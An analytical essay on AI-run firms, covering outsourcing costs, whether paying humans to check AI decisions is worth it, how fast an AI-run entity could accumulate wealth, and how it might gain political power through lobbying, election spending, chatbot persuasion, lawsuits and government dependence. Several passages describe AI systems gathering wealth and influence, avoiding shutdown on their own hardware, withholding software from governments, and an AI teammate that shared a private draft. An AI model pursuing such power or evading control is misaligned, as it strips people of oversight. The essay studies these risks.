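Lower management costs make firms larger only if the cost of buying from outside does not fall even more. According to Coase, firms bring work in-house to avoid the costs of learning prices, negotiating, writing contracts and checking compliance. *The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI agents may do these tasks at very low cost.

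AI could lead the kitchenware company either to outsource its photographs or to keep them in-house. An employee does the work for $40 a bowl, and managing the employee adds $10. A freelancer charges $35, and finding, briefing and checking the freelancer adds $25. The company therefore keeps the work in-house, at $50 a bowl instead of $60. If AI removes the cost of managing the employee and cuts the cost of dealing with freelancers to $2, the freelancer becomes cheaper, at $37 against $40. If AI cuts the cost of dealing with freelancers only to $10, the employee remains cheaper, at $40 against $45.

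Forecasts differ on whether AI will favour a few large firms or many small ones. Crane expects AI's near-unlimited scalability to produce a few "megafirms". Hadfield and Koh describe a model in which falling organisational costs suddenly turn an economy of many specialists into one of a few large firms active in many industries. *The Headless Firm* (2026) instead predicts "scalable boutiques", small firms that can handle a lot of work, and *Going Headless?* (2026) predicts that customers' own agents will assemble services that customers used to buy as a bundle. Davis thinks much of this has already happened in retail, where many online shops are little more than a web page that takes orders, forwards them to vendors and collects payment.

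However, some of Coase's costs may rise. Shahidi and colleagues note that when AI makes applying for jobs nearly effortless, employers receive far more applications and find it harder to choose. AI agents that lie in negotiations would give suppliers a reason to demand tighter contracts and more checks. *Redrawing the AI Map* points out that a firm must often be able to defend AI-supported work. If a chain of cheap contractors does that work, nobody in particular may be responsible for defending it.

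Even Patel does not expect a single company to absorb the economy. A firm's internal plans need the outside test of profit and loss, and a firm that grows too large risks drifting away from what customers want.

Smaller firms would not necessarily spread power more widely. A thousand small companies that rent the same model may price, hire and make mistakes in similar ways, even though ordinary measures of market share would count them as a thousand competitors. Hadfield and Koh suggest that firms may even prefer the model their trading partners use, if agents of the same type work better together.

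### When is it worth paying a human to check?

A human-run firm that uses AI pays people to check what the AI does, and an AI-run rival saves that money. Which firm wins depends on whether the checking is worth more to the human-run firm than it costs.

Say the kitchenware company's AI gets 2 percent of its decisions wrong. Human review costs $4 per decision and cuts the error rate to 0.5 percent. Review then prevents 15 errors in every 1,000 decisions, so reviewing a decision is worth, on average, 1.5 percent of what an error costs the firm.

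| Loss from one error | Share the firm pays | Saved by review, per decision | Cost of review | Worth it for the firm? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $200 | All | $3 | $4 | No |
| $1,000 | All | $15 | $4 | Yes |
| $1,000 | One fifth | $3 | $4 | No |

The first row might be a refund sent to the wrong customer. Letting the AI decide makes sense here, because an owner who insisted on a human check would lose a dollar each time. Human review saves money only when an error costs the firm more than about $267.

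The second and third rows could both describe a batch of pans with loose handles, where each bad decision does $1,000 of harm. In the third row, the injured customers recover only a fifth of that, perhaps because most never sue or because the company has too little money to pay them. Review would still prevent $15 of harm for $4, but $12 of that benefit goes to customers and only $3 to the company, so the company saves money by dropping review.

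A company that makes a million decisions a year and drops review saves $4 million in wages and pays $3 million for 15,000 extra errors. That puts it $1 million ahead of a rival that keeps review, so it can cut its prices, while its customers bear another $12 million in losses. If it had to pay for all the harm, dropping review would leave it $11 million a year worse off. The liability rule determines which company has lower costs, even though both use the same AI.

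Limited liability can therefore act as a subsidy for firms that don't check their AI's work, especially firms with few assets. Compulsory insurance, like that in the Argentine lower-house bill, removes much of this advantage if insurers charge those firms more. Requiring human approval doesn't reduce errors if the person approves everything unread. If the law requires a signature and a nominee provides one for ten cents, the company has complied, but its error rate is still 2 percent.

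Better AI weakens the case for human review even when firms pay for all the harm they do. If the AI's own error rate fell to 0.5 percent and a reviewer could only bring it down to 0.3 percent, review would prevent $2 of loss on a $1,000 error and still cost $4. Fagan expects oversight to erode in this way, much as nobody asks an accountant to check a calculator by hand. Directors might one day satisfy their duties by confirming that the software is up to date. Reviewers can also make results worse. Hadfield and Koh mention a fact-checking experiment in which the AI alone did better than people and AI together. They also describe a model that gives the last word to whoever corrects errors most often relative to how often they introduce new ones. That is probably still a human in most firms, but under the model it could become an AI.

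The same reasoning about who bears the cost applies to jobs. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models firms whose laid-off workers stop buying from them. Suppose automating a task saves $10 but costs the industry $30 in lost sales. A monopolist would lose the whole $30, so it keeps the worker. Each of five equal competitors would lose only $6 of its own sales by automating a task, so they all automate and together end up poorer. In this model, more competition leads firms to automate more than they would if they decided together. The effect should be weak in any one industry, because few industries sell mainly to their own former workers, but it could matter if most industries automated at once.

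Fagan adds that AI-run firms might have a tax advantage. A program that files simple tax returns for customers, and that nobody can trace to an owner, might pay no tax on its income and undercut firms that do. The program would have to stay hidden, though, because a registered company can be taxed on its profits even if nobody owns it.

### What could hold AI-run firms back

Firms and their customers may change much more slowly than the technology. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call advanced AI transformative but expect its effects to arrive only as fast as people and organisations change. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks whose results are easy to verify and its performance on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. Running a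 company is mostly open-ended work, and it may take years to see that a strategy is bad.

Mollick hears from executives at large firms that a few teams of two or three people have become ten to a hundred times more productive with AI, but that this has led to political infighting within the company rather than a general boom. These are the executives' impressions, not measurements. He also describes a Google study that put an AI teammate on more than 20 real teams for five months. The AI got a lot of work done, but it also shared an unfinished draft whose owner wanted to keep it private, and took minor problems to senior people.

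The best reply is that a new firm has no existing departments to resist change. If established companies change slowly, an AI-run entrant has longer to take their customers. Shahidi and colleagues expect some markets to be designed around AI agents from the start, without the long process of reorganising human work. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* also disputes that advanced AI will spread slowly once it exists. The reply is weaker for work that requires open-ended judgment, because a new firm needs a sound strategy at least as much as an established one does.

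Trust is a harder problem for entrants. Customers often want to deal with a human, particularly if something may go wrong. Fagan suggests splitting the service so that, for example, software prepares a tax return and a human handles any audit. Customers' own AI agents may also help. Shahidi and colleagues expect shopping agents to compare far more sellers than a person would and to ignore advertising that contains no information, which would give a cheap, unknown seller a better chance. That seller would still need some record of honest dealing, and dealers who can start a new company cheaply can easily abandon one with a bad record.

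Licences protect human firms more directly. An AI-run law firm or clinic would have to employ qualified people. An AI-run company could hire one accountant to sign thousands of returns, but an accountant who may lose the right to practise has a reason to read at least some of them. A licence in effect makes the $4 review compulsory, which removes much of the AI-run firm's saving.

Raising money may be difficult too. Jensen and Meckling reasoned that investors pay founders less for shares in a firm whose managers they cannot watch. Patel's all-knowing AI managers would make that discount larger. A human-fronted entity can at least give investors the usual rights to vote and to dismiss its managers. An ownerless entity cannot sell shares without ceasing to be ownerless, so it has to borrow or fund itself from profits. It also pays no dividends, which helps it grow once it is profitable.

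Software's inability to do physical work protects human managers less than it seems to, because an AI can hire people to do that work, as Luna does at Andon Market. *Looking back from 2041*, a fictional history, has companies automating their management years before cheap robots replace their manual workers. That order is plausible, since software already does office work. Acquiring land and building factories and power lines takes years whoever is in charge, so a clever manager is a smaller advantage in steel than in software.

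### Which industries would go first?

An AI-run firm has the best chance where a computer can check the output, errors do little damage, and the firm needs no licence and can rent everything it uses. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Australian government, finds that AI agents are strongest in software engineering, where a program can test the result and mistakes show up quickly. Agents struggle in law, where checking takes a qualified person, and in long-range planning, where early errors compound. The report also distinguishes capability from reliability, since an agent that can do a task once may not do it every time, and businesses need agents that can.

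Small software products, automated newsletters and online shops that never handle their own stock are therefore the most likely first cases. Fagan's newsletter needs almost no human work. A program gathers the articles, sends them to subscribers and takes the payments, and a bad issue does little damage. Simple tax filing could follow if customers accept having a human involved only in audits. Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to be adopted early in job search and property, where people already pay intermediaries. But their forecast is about customers using AI, and a mistake with a house costs far more than $267. Medicine, law and construction would probably come late.

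Nobody has yet given similar businesses to AI managers and to people with the same AI and compared their profits over a few years. The existing controlled studies measure people working with AI. Frontier's *The Future of Work in the AI Era* (2026) cites a study of 5,172 customer-support workers who resolved 15 percent more issues per hour with an AI assistant. It also cites a randomised experiment with 7,137 workers at 66 organisations, in which regular users spent about two fewer hours a week on email but did not otherwise reorganise their work. These gains go to human-run firms, so they raise the standard an AI-run firm has to beat.

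Market results may not settle the question either, because company accounts do not record who made the decisions.

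## How fast could an AI-run entity accumulate wealth?

If AI-managed firms came to earn more than their rivals, the entities behind them could keep accumulating wealth for a very long time, because a company can exist indefinitely. An entity that began with one millionth of the world's wealth would own half of it after about 138 years if its wealth grew ten percentage points a year faster than everyone else's, and after about 28 years if the lead were 50 points. Hardly any investor has kept a ten-point lead for a lifetime. Legislators have made rules for owners that never die, but most of those rules would not cover an AI-run company.

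### A saver without heirs

Family fortunes usually shrink because people spend them and heirs divide what is left. An AI system has to pay for its computing, but it has no heirs and no use for luxuries. If it runs an ownerless entity, no shareholder can demand a dividend, so the entity can reinvest all its profits. When the AI system finds a business that works, it can also copy itself and open another.

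A human-fronted entity has few of these advantages. Its profits belong to a human owner, who may spend them, divide them in a divorce or leave them to heirs. Every AI-run business described so far has people behind it who would get rich if it grew fast. Even an ownerless entity might not save much. Bayern imagined founders who want a service that charges customers no more than it costs to run, and such an entity would not accumulate wealth.

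### The arithmetic

Let s be the entity's share of all wealth at the start, and d the number of percentage points a year by which its wealth grows faster than everybody else's. The entity's wealth divided by everyone else's begins at s/(1 − s). If growth compounds continuously, this ratio multiplies by e^(d/100) every year, and the entity owns half of everything when the ratio reaches 1. The time this takes, in years, is:

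t = ln((1 − s)/s) / (d/100)

The world's households own very roughly $500 trillion, so one millionth of that is about $500 million.

| Starting wealth | Lead of 3 points | Lead of 10 points | Lead of 50 points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $100,000 (Luna's budget at Andon Market) | 744 years | 223 years | 45 years |
| $500 million | 461 years | 138 years | 28 years |
| $500 billion | 230 years | 69 years | 14 years |

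The starting sum matters less than the lead. Luna's budget is 5,000 times smaller than $500 million, but with a ten-point lead, starting from it would add only 85 years to the time needed to reach half. Halving the lead would double the total time.

Thrift alone would give an AI-run entity only a small lead in growth. Suppose everyone earns 6 percent a year on their wealth and people spend half of that, while the entity spends nothing. Its wealth then grows three percentage points a year faster than theirs, and if it starts with one millionth of all wealth, it needs 461 years to own half. Higher returns for everyone help less than one might expect, because people who earn 50 percent a year can spend lavishly and still save most of it. If they spent a tenth of their returns, the entity would lead by five points and need 276 years. To lead by 50 points, it would have to invest far better than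 everyone else for decades.

### Why a lead is hard to keep

Berkshire Hathaway, which Warren Buffett ran for sixty years, has paid no dividend since 1967, so it is the nearest thing to a test of how fast a company can accumulate wealth by keeping its profits. From 1965 to 2024 its shares gained 19.9 percent a year, against 10.4 percent for large American companies. Even so, Berkshire made up less than 2 percent of the value of the American stock market. Most of its lead came early. Over the two decades to 2023 its shares roughly matched the market, and Buffett told shareholders that the company had grown too large for spectacular results.

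Size can also help a fund. Trammell and Patel's December 2025 essay *Capital in the 22nd Century* cites the economist Thomas Piketty's finding that the largest American university endowments earned the highest returns between 1980 and 2010. Large funds can hire better managers and buy into private companies that are closed to small savers. Size probably helps at some scales and hurts at others. A $500 million fund has access to more deals than an ordinary saver, while a $1 trillion fund struggles to find deals large enough to affect its overall return. An entity growing to own half the world's wealth would spend most of that growth at the scale where size hurts.

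The formula also treats everyone else as one group, though some of them would copy the entity. Suppose human family trusts hold 1 percent of all wealth, hire the same AI and reinvest everything. They grow as fast as the ownerless entity, and together they and the entity eventually own nearly all wealth, since everyone else spends more. But the entity started with one ten-thousandth as much as the trusts, so it ends with about one ten-thousandth of the world's wealth. Trammell and Patel expect such trusts to become more common, since a family that spends its capital in an automated economy could never earn it back.

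An AI-run entity could also go bankrupt, or a court could dissolve it. If there were a 1 percent chance each year of one or the other happening, the entity would have about one chance in four of lasting 138 years. Copies of the AI could hold separate funds to spread the risk, but copies that make the same mistakes could all fail together.

### The dispute over automated capital

Leads of 50 points are hard to imagine in today's economy, where machines need workers. Trammell, an economist, and Patel consider an economy where robots could do all the work. Piketty argued in 2013 that inequality keeps growing because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past. A worker with two hands has little use for a third hammer, so as hammers pile up, the return on owning them falls and wages rise. With robots that need no workers, this would no longer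 happen, and nearly all income would go to the owners of capital.

Ownership of capital is already very unequal. In the United States, the Gini coefficient is 0.42 for income, 0.75 for wealth and more than 0.9 for shareholdings, on a scale from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything). Trammell and Patel conclude that those who start rich, save the most and take big investment risks without going bankrupt would come to own almost everything, unless governments worldwide tax capital heavily and progressively.

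Some economists doubt that human work would lose its value. Imas, in *What will be scarce?*, expects spending to move to services that people value because a human provides them, much as 40 percent of American workers once moved off the farms. Trammell's follow-up for Forethought, *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), argues that even a mild taste for human-made things could keep workers' share of total income high, but that this is unlikely in the long run, even if wages rise. Wages in arts, entertainment and recreation are less than 0.6 percent of American output today. Watching a human performer also takes time, which people may prefer to spend on machine-made entertainment if it is far more absorbing. Wages matter to the formula because people can save some of them and narrow the entity's lead.

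Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that capital may take a larger share of income but doubts that it would take all of it. People save only if the return covers depreciation and compensates them for waiting to spend. If AI hardware loses 30 percent of its value a year and savers want another 3 percent, accumulation can continue indefinitely only if capital keeps earning 33 percent a year, however much of it already exists. Falling returns would probably stop accumulation at some point, perhaps when capital takes 70 or 80 percent of income.

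Albrecht makes a good argument about human savers, but an ownerless AI-run entity might have no impatience. It would keep investing at a return of 31 percent, a rate at which people would already have begun to spend their capital. Frank Ramsey suggested in 1928 that the most patient household would end up owning all the capital in an economy, and an entity with nothing to buy would be more patient than any household. So the mechanism Albrecht describes would limit the total amount of capital while letting the AI's share of it grow.

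In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the essay asks about the wrong owners. He argues that if the law lets AIs own capital, they will end up with all of it, because the best returns will go to AIs that pursue them. This argument is incomplete, because a human who owns such an AI would collect the same return. The essay *capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* describes how AIs could gain wealth even if humans own everything at first. Investors never know exactly what a new venture is worth, so the AI agents that run it keep a little of the gain, which they can then invest. If 1 percent of human wealth leaks to AIs in each round of investment, humans hold less than half after 69 rounds.

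The essay compares this with the landed aristocracy, which owned most of the capital before the Industrial Revolution and still lost its dominance to newcomers with factories. But the figure of 69 rounds assumes that no wealth flows back to humans. AIs would also overpay, misjudge ventures and pay taxes. If 3 percent of AI-held wealth returned to humans each round, the AI share would settle at a quarter instead of approaching 100 percent. A legislature can influence how much wealth flows back.

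### Church land and other undying owners

The Church was an owner of this kind in medieval England. When a tenant died, the lord collected a payment from the heir, managed the land while the heir was a child, and took it back if there was no heir. An abbey never died, so every gift of land to an abbey ended these rights for good. Lawyers called this problem mortmain, from the French for "dead hand".

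Edward I's statute of 1279 banned transfers of land to the Church. If a donor broke the ban, the immediate lord could seize the land within a year. If that lord did nothing, the next lord up could seize it, and finally the king. Donors responded with sham lawsuits that they lost to the abbey on purpose, or gave the land to friends who held it for the monks' benefit. Parliament acted against the sham lawsuits in 1285 and the use of friends in 1391, while kings raised money by selling licences to break the rule. These mortmain laws slowed the Church's accumulation of land but did not reverse it. The Church still held perhaps a quarter of England's land when Henry VIII confiscated the monasteries' estates in the 1530s.

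Fagan proposes something similar for software whose owner nobody can trace, quoting the economist Tyler Cowen's worry that people will program an AI to serve them, "renounce ownership, and enjoy its services tax-free". The first person to gain decrypted access to an untraceable AI would become its owner and owe the tax. If the AI isn't worth capturing, the government or a charity would pay a bounty. Like the statute of 1279, this rewards private people for enforcing the law. The proposal would not apply to a registered company that owns its own software, because nobody has abandoned that software.

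English judges developed the rule against perpetuities from 1682 to stop the dead from controlling property for ever. Roughly, a gift to a future person must take effect within 21 years of the death of someone who was alive when the donor made the gift. The rule limits trusts and wills that delay when later generations receive property. A company owns its assets outright, so an AI-run company could hold the same land for a thousand years without breaking the rule. Several American states have abolished the rule even for family trusts.

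Peter Thellusson, a London merchant who died in 1797, left most of a fortune of about £600,000 to accumulate until all his sons, grandsons and great-grandsons then living had died. Alarmed contemporaries calculated that it would reach many millions, and in 1800 Parliament limited most such accumulations to about 21 years. The courts let Thellusson's will stand, but by the time the last of those descendants died in 1856, lawsuits and poor management had consumed most of the growth, and the heirs received little more than the original sum. An AI might manage a fund better than those trustees did, but people could still sue it.

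American law limits charitable foundations more directly. A private foundation generally has to spend about 5 percent of its assets each year and may not hold more than about 20 percent of a business. Trammell and Patel point out that the spending rule would barely constrain a foundation in a fast-growing automated economy, since one earning 50 percent a year could pay out 5 percent and still grow by 45 percent. Neither rule applies to an ordinary company or LLC, so a founder could avoid both by not seeking charitable status.

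### Taxing an owner that does not die

The American federal estate tax takes 40 percent of a large fortune above an exemption of $15 million. Paying it in full every thirty years would reduce the growth of a family's fortune by about 1.7 percentage points a year. An ownerless entity would never pay it, and would avoid taxes on dividends too. The United States also penalises companies that hoard profits, but only when they do so to spare their shareholders tax, which an entity without shareholders cannot do. A memberless LLC creates a further gap, because tax law normally taxes an LLC's profits through its members. Congress could close that gap by taxing every such entity as a corporation. The 21 percent corporate tax would then apply, but human-owned corporations pay it as well, so it would do little to reduce the AI's lead.

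Some countries already tax foundations or trusts periodically in place of inheritance tax. Germany taxes family foundations every thirty years roughly as if the founder had died and left the assets to two children. Britain charges many trusts up to 6 percent of their value every ten years. A legislature could extend either tax to ownerless companies, but the British one would have little effect on an entity with a ten-point lead, lengthening the 138 years to about 147.

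An annual tax could do more. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, model an extreme case in which an AI entity owns all capital and spends only on its own goals, so taxes on wages and shopping raise nothing from it. Taxing its capital too heavily now leaves less to tax later. In the simplest version, the best annual tax on the entity's capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4 percent. In one example where people care more about evening out their consumption over time, it is 11 percent. The tax doesn't change the share that this AI spends on its own goals, which weakens Albrecht's objection that savers escape a capital tax by consuming more.

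A tax that suits people's consumption may still leave the AI owning everything, as it does in that model. If an entity with a ten-point lead pays a 4 percent annual tax on its wealth and people spend the revenue, its lead falls to six points, and it still owns half of all wealth after 230 years. If a public fund instead invests the revenue on people's behalf and grows at the same rate as their other wealth, the entity's share levels off at 60 percent. The tax would have to be larger than the lead to push the share down towards zero.

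Collecting the tax is the harder problem. Albrecht warns that owners will move mobile capital elsewhere and leave workers with lower wages, and Trammell and Patel accept that only international agreement would prevent this. A single country can still tax what its own residents pay. In the simulation in Wossnig's *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), taxes on companies, robots and computing miss most of the licence fees that foreign owners of AI collect, while a levy on the payments where they originate reaches them. This finding also applies to AI-run entities because, as Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka observe in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026), inequality within a country is the same whether foreigners or autonomous AIs take the gains.

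### Why antitrust law would not be enough

Antitrust law applies to AI-run companies as it does to others, but it protects competition in particular markets and does not limit a company's total wealth. In the United States, a company may even keep a monopoly that it won with a better product. An entity with 3 percent of sales in each of a thousand industries would be immensely rich and might never give enforcers grounds for an antitrust case.

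Antitrust law assumes that an economy can function without giant firms and that officials can police how companies behave, and Crane thinks AI will undermine both assumptions. Crane expects that breaking up firms or forcing competition inside them would not work for long, so governments would regulate the AI's goals directly, for example by ordering it to maximise social welfare and share the surplus. An ownerless entity would have no shareholders to lobby against such an order. But regulators, like owners today, could rewrite an AI's instructions without knowing what other aims training had given it.

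## How could an AI-run entity turn wealth into political power?

Only a government can tax or restrain a rich AI-run entity, so the entity would have good reason to influence governments. It could use the same methods as companies run by people, such as hiring lobbyists or threatening to leave the country. Research on those companies suggests that spending money works better for getting officials to listen and keeping the law as it is than for winning elections.

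### Lobbying and access

Political donors get easier access to senior officials. In an experiment published in 2016 by the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, a campaign group asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its local members, all of whom had donated to political campaigns. The group told only some of the offices, chosen at random, about the donations. Senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often when they knew the visitors were donors.

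Getting a meeting with a politician does not guarantee their vote. In 2003 Stephen Ansolabehere and two colleagues reviewed about 40 studies of whether contributions change how members of Congress vote. About three-quarters of the results showed no significant effect, or the opposite of the expected effect. Donors often give to politicians who already agree with them, which makes contributions seem to influence votes more than they do.

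Lobbying on narrow questions seems to pay better. Raquel Alexander, Stephen Mazza and Susan Scholz calculated in 2009 that companies lobbying for an American tax break on foreign profits saved more than $220 for every dollar they spent. That overstates the typical return, because the campaign succeeded. Frank Baumgartner and colleagues followed 98 issues in Washington for a book published the same year and found that the richer side had little advantage, largely because existing policy is so hard to change. This would help AI-run companies, which would only need to stop new restrictions, because most countries already let a human owner approve whatever an AI decides.

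Political scientists also disagree about how much the rich get their way overall. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 proposed policy changes in the United States and concluded in 2014 that average citizens had almost no independent influence, while wealthy people and business groups had a lot. Critics replied that rich and middle-income Americans wanted the same thing in about 90 percent of the cases, and that when the two groups disagreed, the rich won 53 percent of the time. If the critics are right, ordinary people are protected partly because the rich want many of the same things, such as clean air and good roads. An AI-run entity might share fewer of those wants, which would weaken that protection.

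An AI could read every bill and answer every public consultation with comments written in different voices. People have already done something similar with cruder software. When the US telecoms regulator asked for comments on internet rules in 2017, it received more than 22 million, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. One college student submitted 7.7 million of them. An AI could make such comments much harder to spot, though officials who expect fakes may stop counting comments.

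Software has more trouble replacing personal connections. Jordi Blanes i Vidal and two colleagues found in 2012 that lobbyists who had worked for a US senator lost 24 percent of their revenue when that senator left office, because clients had been paying for the connection. The imaginary kitchenware company could hire such a lobbyist, who might never learn that an AI was giving the instructions.

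### Election money

Americans who want to spend without limit on elections usually give to a super PAC, a committee that can raise any sum for independent expenditures. The economist Steven Levitt compared congressional races in which the same two candidates met more than once. He found that an extra $100,000 in campaign spending, in 1990 dollars, won a candidate less than a third of a percentage point of the vote. More recently, John Sides, Lynn Vavreck and Christopher Warshaw found that television advertising wins votes, especially in contests that voters know little about.

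The midterm elections of November 2026 are an example of heavy political spending by an unpopular industry. People controlled all of the money, which came from the companies and investors behind AI. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 seats in Congress. One network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation. Its largest donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Marc Andreessen, the investor who gave the chatbot Truth Terminal its bitcoin. Its rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic.

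The model for these groups was Fairshake, a cryptocurrency industry super PAC. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) tallies what the crypto and AI industries spent. Their side had lost nine of the twelve competitive races decided by the morning after the election.

| Contest | Main industry spending | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | $8.1 million from Leading the Future against Alex Bores; about $15 million from Public First for Bores | Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety |
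| South Carolina, Senate | AI groups spent $4.1 million (White) or $4.8 million (Stan) for Darline Graham | Graham lost |
| Ohio, Senate | Crypto groups spent $64 million against Sherrod Brown and for Jon Husted | Brown won |
| Nebraska, Senate | Crypto groups spent $13.5 million against Dan Osborn | Osborn lost |
| Colorado 8th District | Public First spent $600,000 against Gabe Evans | Evans lost |

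Fairshake claimed a success rate of about 92 percent. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows that it won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of the 18 competitive races. By autumn the AI groups were similarly cautious. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that only 5 percent of their direct spending went to contested general-election races. The public's dislike of data centres probably explains some of this caution. On election day, voters rejected them in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

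The money may have had some effect despite these defeats. Much of it backed Republicans in a year when Democrats won control of Congress, and some of those candidates might otherwise have lost by more. In New York the two AI networks spent against each other. Other rich donors did badly too, though a Californian wealth tax was trailing the next day (Gioino 2026, *This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics*).

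A super PAC can also gain influence without winning many races, if politicians fear becoming its next target. White thinks Fairshake's power in Congress came largely from this fear, which Brown's return has weakened. An ownerless entity might sustain such a threat better than human donors, because it would not retire or lose interest. It could promise to oppose any senator who voted to tax it, however many years later. But the threat would work only if the entity kept winning, and voters who learned that an AI was paying for the advertisements might vote the other way.

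### Persuasion at scale

Unlike a television advertisement, a chatbot can answer each voter's objections. Several large experiments have compared people who discussed politics with a chatbot for a few minutes to people who did not. The largest is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) measured support for candidates in American, Canadian and Polish elections. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) compared chatbots with real campaign advertisements, and *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) repeated the comparison with newer models. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take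 political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) asked people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses.

| Experiment | Participants | Effect straight afterwards | Effect later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chen and colleagues, 2025 | 10,417 | About the same as a campaign advertisement | 57 percent left after five weeks, in one of two studies |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | 76,977 in Britain | Opinions moved 9.4 points out of 100 on average | 36 to 42 percent left after a month |
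| Lin and colleagues, 2025 | Over 2,300 in the American study | Supporters of the other candidate moved almost 4 points out of 100 | About a third left after more than a month |
| Chen and colleagues, 2026 | 19,145 | Support on an immigration question rose 20 percentage points, against 13.5 for an advertisement | Not measured |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | 14,779 in Britain | Petition signing rose 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another | Not measured |

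Chatbots thus went from matching campaign advertisements to beating them in less than a year. In the 2025 British experiments, extra training and better instructions increased persuasiveness more than making the models bigger did. The most effective instruction was to pack the conversation with facts, though many of the resulting claims were wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that an AI tuned for maximum effect would move opinions by 15.9 points, and that about 30 percent of its checkable claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16 percent on average. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one point.

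A small model with downloadable weights, once trained for persuasion, did as well as a much larger commercial one. An AI-run company could run such a model on its own computers, where nobody could shut it off the way OpenAI could shut off the chatbot running for mayor of Cheyenne.

In the petition experiments, the methods that shifted opinions most did not produce the most signatures. The extra signatures came mainly from people who already agreed with the cause. An AI-run entity might therefore gain more by mobilising existing sympathisers, such as customers who like its low prices, than by arguing with its opponents.

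All of these experiments paid people to take part, but few voters would choose to spend nine minutes debating tax policy with a company's chatbot. Participants in the American election study also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and Nature Asia (2025) warns that the effect may not carry over to real campaigns. Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to include the cost of finding an audience. They estimated that a chatbot would cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for ordinary campaigning, but that ordinary campaigning was far easier to scale up.

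The Ohio race suggests that even ordinary persuasion is hard to scale up. At $100 a voter, $64 million should have persuaded 640,000 people, about three times the margin by which Brown had lost in 2024, but Brown still won. The $100 estimate is for changing opinions on a policy, which may be easier than changing a vote, and the other side was campaigning too. Each additional voter probably also costs more to persuade, because a campaign reaches the most persuadable people first. An AI-run entity would face the same rising cost unless it already had an audience, such as the users of a popular assistant or companion app, who would come back every day without being paid.

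### Lawsuits and friendlier jurisdictions

A company can also fight a law in court. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, expects AI agents to become "consumers of law" that use contracts and courts to pursue their goals. Drafting a claim would cost an AI-run company very little, so it could challenge every inspection, fine and planning decision. The government could also draft its replies with AI, but judges would still have limited time, so cases could take longer, and delay often helps whoever is resisting a rule.

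A lawsuit can have political effects even when it fails. In 2011, Australia passed a law requiring plain cigarette packs. That year the tobacco company Philip Morris moved ownership of its Australian business to a company in Hong Kong, then used a treaty between Hong Kong and Australia to challenge the law. A tribunal dismissed the case in 2015 as an abuse of the treaty. Meanwhile, New Zealand's government held back its own plain-packaging law to see how the legal challenges to Australia's would end.

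American federal courts generally require a company to appear through a licensed lawyer, and they can punish lawyers for baseless claims. An AI-run company that wanted to file a thousand weak lawsuits would therefore have to find lawyers willing to sign them. It could most easily bring claims that are credible but expensive to answer.

Some companies get better rules by moving or threatening to move. In 2024, after a Delaware judge struck down Elon Musk's pay package, Tesla moved its registration to Texas, and other companies talked of leaving too. Company fees bring in more than a fifth of Delaware's revenue, and in March 2025 the state made it harder for shareholders to sue over deals with controlling shareholders. An AI-run company could make the same threat more easily, since it has no executives with homes and children in school. Argentina's government already wants such companies to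 register there.

Registering elsewhere does not move a company's customers or warehouses, though. A country can still tax sales to its own residents and inspect what arrives at its ports. The threat to leave is strongest against small jurisdictions that depend on registration fees, and a company that needs a large market has to accept many of that market's rules.

### Governments that need the money

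A government may protect a company because it needs the company's taxes. In 2016 the European Commission ordered Ireland to collect up to €13 billion in unpaid tax from Apple, one of the country's most important employers and taxpayers. Ireland fought the order in court and lost in 2024. Irish ministers had sensible reasons to take Apple's side without any bribe or threat, since a reputation for low and predictable tax had brought in many foreign companies.

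A government can also come to depend on a company's services. In 2022, Ukraine's army relied on SpaceX's Starlink satellites for internet access. When Ukraine asked for coverage near Crimea to support an attack on the Russian fleet, Elon Musk, who controls SpaceX, refused. An AI-run company that handled a country's payments or hospital records could also refuse a government's request, and there might be no human owner for the government to reason with.

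However, a government that depends on an asset does not have to obey whoever runs it. Many oil-producing states took over the foreign oil companies on their territory and kept producing oil. Taking over an AI-run company could be harder, because the AI could move, delete or withhold the software that makes the company valuable. The entity's bargaining power would depend on how quickly the government could replace it. A government that kept its own copies of the data and had a second supplier would have less to fear.

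### If states no longer needed people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could gradually lose influence, including political power, as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and government, even if no AI set out to take power. People influence the state through votes and protests, but also because it needs workers to tax, soldiers to fight and officials to carry out orders. That need gave rulers reasons to educate people and extend their rights. Those reasons would weaken if AI did the work, paid the taxes and staffed the police. Officials and soldiers may also refuse monstrous orders, and a government that used obedient machines instead would not face such refusals.

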